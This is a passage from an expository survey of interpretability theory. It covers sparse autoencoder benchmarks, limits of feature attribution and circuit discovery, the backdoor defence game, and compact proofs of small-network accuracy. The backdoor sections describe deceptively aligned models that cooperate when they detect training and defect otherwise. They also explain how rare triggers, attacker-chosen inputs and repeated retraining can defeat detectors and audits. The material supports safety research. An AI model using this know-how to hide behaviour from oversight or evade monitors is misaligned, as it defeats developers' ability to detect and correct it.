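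When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it limits the number of active features on every input, while the other designs have softer constraints.

They note that classical theory would lead us to expect a gap between reconstruction and recovery, since dictionary learning is NP-hard and its solutions may not be unique. But TopK succeeded on the same data where the other three designs failed, so worst-case hardness cannot explain their failure. The theory gives reason to treat good reconstruction as weak evidence of recovery, but it did not predict which designs would fail. The setting was also hard, because typical interference is about 0.45 by the √(k/d) estimate from the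 previous section, twice as high as in the synthetic data of Nelson and colleagues.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single SAE feature to detect a concept such as sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others.

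| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder, frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder, frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated feature descriptions were also about as accurate for the SAE kept near its random initialization (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). With 73,728 features in the dictionary, some will match a concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the SAE learned that concept.

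The most successful baseline is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but this still allows a cosine of about 0.6 with any chosen feature, and its encoder could learn freely. When the limit was tightened to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. This supports the point made by Korznikov and colleagues. Trained SAEs still had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons across models and layers, and significantly better probing and editing scores in about two-thirds of them. Training therefore helps, but we can't conclude from a good score alone that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

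### Unreliable benchmarks and irreproducible features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of these tests. Two of SAEBench's scores measure what happens when researchers switch off the features linked to a concept. At some settings, both scores got worse the longer an SAE trained, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. Chanin recommends dropping both scores.

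Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each. The variants differed by more than the variation between seeds on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. The metrics ranked the variants almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed greatly. Developers usually compare similar designs, so many published improvements may be noise. The causal-editing score was one of the seven metrics, yet it did not distinguish a trained SAE from one kept near its random initialization.

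In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with 25 million tokens, and several other scores changed little or went up and down with more data. Agreement with the reference's features rose much more slowly. They counted a feature as matched if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of matched features rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

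Even these figures may overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same initial weights. Runs with different initial weights might agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the two dictionaries converge as data increase, under four assumptions. Two of them are that training approaches the best possible solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. Both are in doubt, so the theorem mainly explains why more data may not be enough. An earlier study by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that the disagreement may be less serious. They found that features that change between seeds carry little predictive information and lie in subspaces that do reappear. Two runs may therefore find the same subspace but different directions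 within it, like the rotated coordinates in the disentanglement theorem.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They postulate that every representation is exactly Az, where A is a fixed dictionary of M "atomic" directions and z has at most K active, non-negative features. For some constant γ > 0, the dictionary must also satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This is the lower bound in the RIP and, as before, it makes the codes unique.

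They prove that the atomic dictionary is also unique in a broad sense if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. No other dictionary that describes every input exactly can use fewer than K features per input, and any smaller one must use at least 2K for some input. In their example, a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. To describe a tree alone, that person needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words are more efficient.

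Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list of features, and they reconstruct imperfectly. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. An SAE with m directions whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every feature with

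pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m. The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on each input and that any two features sometimes occur apart. Larger SAEs should therefore recover more and more features, starting with the most common, and keep those that smaller SAEs found.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. Matching features by when they were active gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other, so the agreement extended beyond the directions themselves. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, the shared portion was usually about 1% and never more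 than 15%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

A third prediction is about features that seem to split as SAEs grow. In small SAEs, one feature was active for all words beginning with "a". In medium-sized ones, features for narrower groups, such as words beginning with "ab" or "ap", replaced it. In the largest SAE, the broad feature returned alongside the narrow ones. But when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, the broad feature no longer disappeared. The splitting may therefore come mainly from setting k too low.

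This theory is more useful to experimenters than the RIP alone because it predicts things they can measure. They still cannot check its conditions directly, because those conditions concern an unknown dictionary. Its guarantee is also very loose. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem covers on the order of √m features, or 64 for m = 4,096, whereas about 2,900 persisted. Because C is unknown, the theory does not predict what share of features should persist, so a result of 20% would not have refuted it either. A stronger test would compare the measured share with one predicted in advance, and would use activations from inside a language model that generates text.

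### Sparsity, independence and linearity

Most of these theorems fix the number of active features, but that number varies across real inputs and nobody knows the right value. If an SAE allows too few active features, it merges features that often occur together. Peng and colleagues found one feature in a small SAE that responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Their largest SAE had a separate feature for each.

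Features in a network are correlated, unlike the independent features in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues. Neighbouring inputs also depend on each other, which a standard SAE ignores. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the training loss is a sum over separate image patches, so shuffling the patches does not change it. The loss therefore does not favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. They added terms that encourage neighbouring patches to share part of their codes. This improved the recovery of true concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, though the data came from their own spatial model, which favours the method. On real activations from DINOv2, the features also matched concepts better, but the SAE lost some fine detail.

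If a network represents a property such as the date along a curve, the postulate x = Dz is only an approximation. Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as covering such a curved surface with flat patches. More patches give a better fit, so there may be no single correct number of features. Two runs could also produce the same patches without either recovering the concept. Peng and colleagues show that small groups of their features can trace out curves for dates and colours. Researchers would have to interpret each group as a whole, but they usually label or edit SAE features one at a time.

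The dependence on frequency may be the most serious limit for safety work. With the same 1/i² frequencies, a dictionary would need on the order of 100 million directions to guarantee recovery of the 10,000th most common feature. Attackers choose backdoor triggers that are rare in ordinary text, so a trigger's feature is among those that an SAE trained on such text is least likely to recover.

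## Limits on attribution, circuit discovery and backdoor defence

Sparse autoencoders are likely to miss the feature of a rare backdoor trigger, so this section considers three other kinds of method. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, circuit discovery searches for the components that produce a behaviour, and backdoor defences check whether an input is a trigger. Theorists have proved limits on all three, but the bad cases in some proofs are more likely to arise in practice than those in others.

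### Attribution and random guessing

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a score for one prediction. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the features might be income and debt. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the prediction f(x) with the model's average output over a baseline distribution, such as the training data. Both are complete, which means that the scores Φⱼ add up to the difference:

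Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E f(X), with X from the baseline.

Both are also linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores can be useless for inferring how a model behaves near x. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output, and applies some rule to the scores. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of a correct answer over all models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models that behave in the second. For every complete and linear method, every rule and every pair of behaviours,

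specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss does equally well. The theorem requires only that the model class include certain simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be uniform between −1 and 1, and let x = 0.5. Completeness fixes the score at f(0.5) − E f(X). For the model f(x) = x, this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A second model rises linearly from about −0.97 at x = −1 to 0.6 at x = 0.4, falls linearly to 0.4 at x = 0.6, and stays flat after that. Its output at 0.5 is also 0.5 and its average is also 0, so it gets the same score. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The score depends on outputs far from x, which can offset any change in the model's behaviour near x. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model may ignore all but one of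 them.

The theorem concerns the worst models, so a rule might still work for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rule's average performance across models can also be poor. For f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is a standard Gaussian and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

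Their experiments used ten trained networks for each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then varied the feature and reran the network to check. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, including the gradient, which the theorem does not cover.

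Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and the user asks whether changing a feature by 5% can change the output by 1%. Their test tries random values and reports an effect only if one of the tries produces it. With one feature, each try finds an existing effect with a probability of about 0.4, so five tries find it with 92% probability. With ten features, the probability per try falls to about 0.4¹⁰, so the test needs roughly 20,000 tries. That is practical for a watermark of ten pixels, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features.

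Another option is to learn more about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because a function can have any slope at x and still take any value a short distance away. They become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the slope changes. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of depth at most K. This is a weak standard, since the proof uses samples of about 2^K inputs, or a million when K is 20. Every real tree has a finite depth, so whether SHAP is informative depends on what the user knows about the tree as well as on the tree itself.

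Even an accurate attribution can mislead about the world. Let x₁ be a signal plus noise, and x₂ the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal, so it has to use x₂, although x₂ has no association with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient among the methods that give non-zero scores to variables like x₂. *Signal or noise?* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks trained on the same heart recordings from different random seeds. The networks may have learned different rules, in which case each map could be right about its network and still be poor evidence about the heart.

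### The cost of finding a small circuit

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find small circuits in multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. One version of the problem is to find a set of at most u neurons that reproduces the network's output on one input when all the other neurons are switched off. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten neurons.

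Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that matches its output on one given input is NP-complete. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, because even checking one proposed circuit may require a search through all the inputs. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or if we accept a circuit that is a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest.

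Such proofs construct networks whose weights encode a problem from another field, so that finding a small circuit would solve that problem. Nothing in ordinary training favours such networks. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that fail in only a small number of cases. But they count cases across all possible networks, so an algorithm could fail on many networks and still work on the ones people train. Boolean satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet existing solvers often handle it well. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input circuit problem into satisfiability and using those solvers.

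They defend worst-case analysis as a suitable starting point when researchers know little about their problems. They also doubt that trained networks have structure that makes circuits easy to find, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. These results are weak evidence against such structure, since most of those methods never attempt the hard search.

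Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a less ambitious goal, and it is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. One method lists the n neurons in any order and keeps only the first k. The behaviour is present when all the neurons are kept and absent when none are, so at some k adding a single neuron restores it. Binary search finds such a k in about log₂ n tests, or 20 for a million neurons.

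Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show how much we give up by adopting this goal. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means XOR. The network combines their outputs with XOR, which cancels everything except x₂.

| Type of circuit | Requirement, besides reproducing the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
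| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁⊕x₂ |
| Smallest | No smaller circuit works | x₂ |

A greedy search removes one component at a time until it can't remove another without changing the output. This takes at most on the order of n² tests and guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the toy network, the search removes the component that computes 0 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five changes the output, even though x₂ alone would be enough. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, also removes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small. Adolfi and colleagues think it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would also explain why its circuits can contain superfluous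 parts.

Hadad and colleagues also replaced tests on sample inputs with proofs. They connected a network and its circuit to the same input, then used verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a continuous region of inputs. Verification is itself hard in the worst case, but the software worked on the small vision networks they used. Circuits chosen by testing samples stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

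### Circuits that change with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines a more practical problem. Many methods measure how much a connection matters by replacing its activation with the one from an altered input and recording the change in output. They average this effect over a dataset and keep the most important connections. Measuring the effects exactly requires separate runs for each connection, so the popular edge attribution patching method estimates them from gradients.

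On GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was about half the mean. With the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues then ran variants of the method on three simple language tasks and three models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
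|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 connections share about 72. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is surprising because a new dataset of the same size would normally vary about as much as a resample. The first figure may therefore exaggerate the instability. The last row is not fully comparable, because one of the tasks had no paraphrased prompts.

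The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs. But two of these circuits, one with 10 connections and the other with 28, shared only about three. On the other two tasks, every circuit disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of inputs, so none was a good explanation.

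Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because small samples and gradient approximations also cause it. NP-hardness doesn't explain the instability either, since these methods rank connections by score and don't search for the smallest circuit. Someone deciding whether to trust a circuit will learn more from resampling the data than from the complexity theorem.

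### The backdoor game

Hard cases matter more when an attacker can choose them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment. They define a game for a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
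2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D.

Defence is possible because the trigger x* is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ at x* and use either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version. The defender could then do no better than chance.

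If the defender has unlimited computing power, the VC dimension d of the class essentially determines who wins. The defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(dε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender's strategy is to relearn the function. The defender draws a sample small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, labels it with the suspect function, and uses it to predict the label of the suspect input. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

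In the proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 15dε. Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch, because the defender can use larger samples without hitting an altered input. For a linear probe with a VC dimension of 4,097, the proof gives a 99% guarantee only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in six million.

If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can win by making D uniform over d inputs that the class shatters and labelling those inputs at random to get f. Flipping the label of x* gives another random labelling, so the backdoored function can't be distinguished from an original.

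For neural networks, d is so large that the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that the defence may work better than the bound suggests, because the defence relies on a learning algorithm and so benefits whenever learning works better in practice than VC theory guarantees.

### Defences that run in reasonable time

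The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn the class, the defender can use it instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence. The converse is false in an idealized model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs. No efficient learner can predict these functions, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no similar function to substitute. The authors conjecture that a version with ordinary programs exists.

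Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰.

- A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. With 1,000 leaves, an honest tree sends at most about 0.1% of inputs that deep.
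- The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, where a and b are the depths of the leaves.
- The backdoor is valid only if a + b is at least 40. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 20, and b must then be above 20.

The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. This takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer.

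The obvious check for a backdoor in a logical formula, looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, can fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs, so the trigger produces no unusual combination at any single gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, sufficiently expressive classes of functions also allow some backdoors that no efficient defender can detect.

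### Selection by attackers and by training

If a monitor fails on one input in a million, ordinary users rarely encounter a failure, but someone who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding one. An average-case guarantee can still be useful against a limited random search, because by the union bound k random tries raise the chance of a failure at most k-fold. It gives little protection against an attacker who can calculate a failing input from the weights.

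For the same reason, the attribution theorem matters most when whoever provides the explanation has something to hide. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless. A rejected loan applicant needs protection from such a model, but an engineer debugging her own model can query it. The circuit-discovery theorem matters less, because few developers have a reason to train a network whose smallest circuit is hard to find.

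Training itself can also select bad cases. ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, with the training process in the role of the attacker. A deceptively aligned model cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, notes that current training methods improve average performance on the training distribution but give no good worst-case guarantees.

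Training can favour models that evade detection if developers act on their detectors' results, though it does not do so automatically. Suppose an audit passes every good model and 5% of bad ones, and 99 out of 100 training runs produce a bad model. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with a bad one 83% of the time, without anyone intending it. This figure can't be inferred from the audit's 5% error rate alone, because it also depends on how often training produces bad models.

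Christiano and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the analogy. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, since it depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. Relearning is also a doubtful defence when ordinary learning produced the deception. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the computation by which a model concludes that it is being trained. Real defenders can also observe the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out.

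A defence may not need worst-case assumptions about everything. In the game the attacker chooses the original function, but nobody selects a cooperative model because it is hard to defend. Christiano and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which f comes from a fixed distribution and only the backdoor is adversarial. Given a suspect function f′, the defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

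P(h) · exp(−m|h − f′|),

where P is a prior, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions differ, and m controls how closely h must match. The defender raises the alarm if h and f′ disagree on the suspect input. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most exp(2mε), so a backdoor that alters few inputs has little influence on the defender's prediction, even at the trigger. This defence needs h to be accurate only on average over original functions, and it still holds for every backdoor the attacker might choose.

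## Proofs of accuracy for small networks

The decision-tree defence was fast because the defender knew how a tree computes its answer and could check the depth of one leaf. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure this kind of knowledge. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy.

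Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number b. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, b is never higher than the network's true average accuracy. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, not counting the time spent finding the proof. Unlike a generalization bound, the guarantee is computed from the trained weights and doesn't depend on a random sample.

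Two ways to prove a lower bound b on a network's accuracy require no understanding of the network. Running it on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, while returning b = 0 takes none. Running it on half the inputs can prove a bound of at most 50%. An explanation of the network has to offer a better tradeoff between computation and the bound than these methods do.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

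Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had a single attention head and no other layers. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The computation has three parts. The QK circuit compares the last number with every number in the list and sets how much attention each one gets. The OV circuit turns each number in the list into a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the head averages these scores, weighted by attention. The direct path adds scores that depend only on the last number. The answer is the number with the highest total score.

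The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, almost regardless of the last number in the list. In the list 39, 40, 39, 39, for example, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect.

The first short proof needs only part of this explanation. If we ignore order, a wrong answer beats 40 on the list 12, 40, 7, 25 only if a certain sum is positive. The sum has one term for each number in the list, and each term depends only on that number, the last number and the two answers being compared. The sum for this list is the average of the sums for 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25, so if the network is right on both of those lists, it is also right on the original. The program therefore only has to check lists with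 at most three different numbers, which leaves at most about a million cases. It can reuse stored results, so each case takes few operations.

This is called the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (64 here). Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 "sub-cubic" proofs, which never consider three tokens together. With the cubic proof and brute force, this makes 102 strategies. The table shows averages over the 151 networks, with the amount of computation rounded to powers of two.

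| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder sums | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified QK circuit | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, QK matrices simplified separately | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |

Brute force takes about four million times as many operations as the cubic proof. With only as many operations as the proof uses, it could check about four lists. The gap grows with longer lists: for a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

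The trade-off is less clear among the sub-cubic proofs. They all take close to 2²¹ or 2²² operations, but their guarantees range from 70% to almost zero. Some have lower growth rates, which would matter for a larger vocabulary but makes little difference here.

Random sampling is a much easier way to estimate average accuracy alone, and Gross and colleagues used it for the networks trained on longer lists. The cubic proof also leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists without a guarantee, so a rare trigger could go undetected.

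In Filan's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), lead author Gross said the work began as an attempt to obtain proofs and became a way to measure explanations. He wants a measure that an automated interpretability system can't satisfy by cheating. Many existing tests check whether an explanation is faithful to the network, so they would give a perfect score to an "explanation" that consists of the whole network, whereas proof length penalizes it.

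### Does proof length measure understanding?

Gross and colleagues make two claims: shorter proofs require more understanding, and more faithful understanding gives tighter bounds.

For the first claim, the paper counts a proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. A brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it leaves 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions, one for the score of each of 64 answers on each of 2²⁴ inputs. Across the strategies, proofs that took less computation to check tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions. This is partly because of how the proofs are built, since grouping more inputs together leaves both fewer cases to check and fewer numbers to fill in.

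The individual proofs are better evidence. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part that deals with the OV circuit, and they also had no explanation for how its matrices copy 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions. They did find that replacing the direct path's scores with their average barely changed the bound, which showed that those scores hardly depend on the last number. But the largest reduction in proof length required little understanding. Gross told Filan that the cubic proof relies only on the network getting its answer by attending to a single token.

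The second claim has more direct support. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the QK circuit with its single strongest pattern. This explanation is more faithful to networks in which that pattern dominates more, and the bounds for those networks were tighter even though the proofs were the same length. In the clearest case, the degree of dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

The "cruder sums" row gives another example. A sub-cubic proof often has to find the worst value of a sum in which both terms depend on the same token. Minimizing each term separately may give this token two different values at once. The researchers knew that some terms vary little with their other token, so they could move most of the dependence on the shared token into one term. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

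### Structureless noise

The shortest proofs have weak guarantees mainly because small errors add up in the worst case. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Replacing each matrix with its main pattern can shorten a proof, but the proof must then bound the effect of the small remainders, which look like random noise.

Suppose every entry of each remainder is +0.1 or −0.1. Adjacent matrices here share a dimension of size 32, so each entry of the product of the four remainders is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each of size 0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.018. A proof that uses only the sizes must allow for all the terms having the same sign, which gives a total of about 3.3. If the network's answer is correct whenever the error is below 1, the network is right but the proof fails. The worst case grows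 from about 6 times the typical error for two matrices to about 181 times for four.

Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise, and it explains the last two rows of the table. Simplifying the product of the QK matrices gives a guarantee of 67.5%, while simplifying the matrices separately gives 31.6%, even with a technique that limits the damage. In this network, the program can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices, which makes the proof longer. Larger networks have nonlinear layers between the matrices. Gross told Filan that a proof for such a network would have to consider all the ways those layers might interact, which is close to running the network on every input.

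Gross often sees a loose bound as a sign of missing understanding. He said that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof and looked closely, he found something about the network he had not understood. But he also gave an example where the reason is understood and a short proof is still hard to find. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal, because the many small terms in their inner product mostly cancel. Proving this for a particular set of a million directions by the obvious method means checking about 500 billion pairs. According to Gross, a much faster method would require either choosing the directions systematically or solving open problems in computer science.

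In that example, we understand why the overlaps are small but have no short proof that they are, so at least some of the difficulty comes from demanding a proof. Gross compares the task to explaining how a person grows. A full proof of that would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a deadly poison, which biologists don't normally try to do. Gross and his colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise fails to build up in a particular network.

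Filan suggested checking a random sample of entries in the matrix product instead of all of them. If at least 1% of the entries were too large, 300 random checks would find one with 95% probability, but they could easily miss a single large entry. Gross liked the idea and said he had started with proofs because the rules for combining them are well established. He also suggested retraining networks to suppress the noise. Another option is to replace proofs with heuristic explanations, which assume that noise is random unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

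### Modular addition

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to transformers with a layer of ReLU neurons. These transformers add two numbers, a and b, and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had treated the neurons as a black box.

Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle. This led them to interpret the layer as a numerical estimate of an integral. For a possible answer c and an angular frequency k, the integral is

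∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each of the 512 neurons contributes one rectangle under the curve for its own frequency.

This interpretation allows a short proof because the curve's height changes at a limited rate. That bounds each rectangle's error for all inputs at once, so the program needs to go through the neurons only once. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, and the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The bound is non-vacuous but more than ten times too large. It also covers only part of the layer's computation, so it does not guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

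The bound is loose because it assumes the rectangles' errors all add up. In the network, an overestimate in one place partly cancels an underestimate nearby. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation with little computation. Gross regards this as a gap in their understanding, since they can see where the rectangles are but not why that placement works so well. A better explanation might shorten the proof here, because the rectangles have an order and a geometry that random noise lacks.

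### Comparing rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare competing explanations of the same networks. Each network takes two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and outputs the result of applying one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues had argued that the networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued that each neuron groups reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move a given object to a given place.

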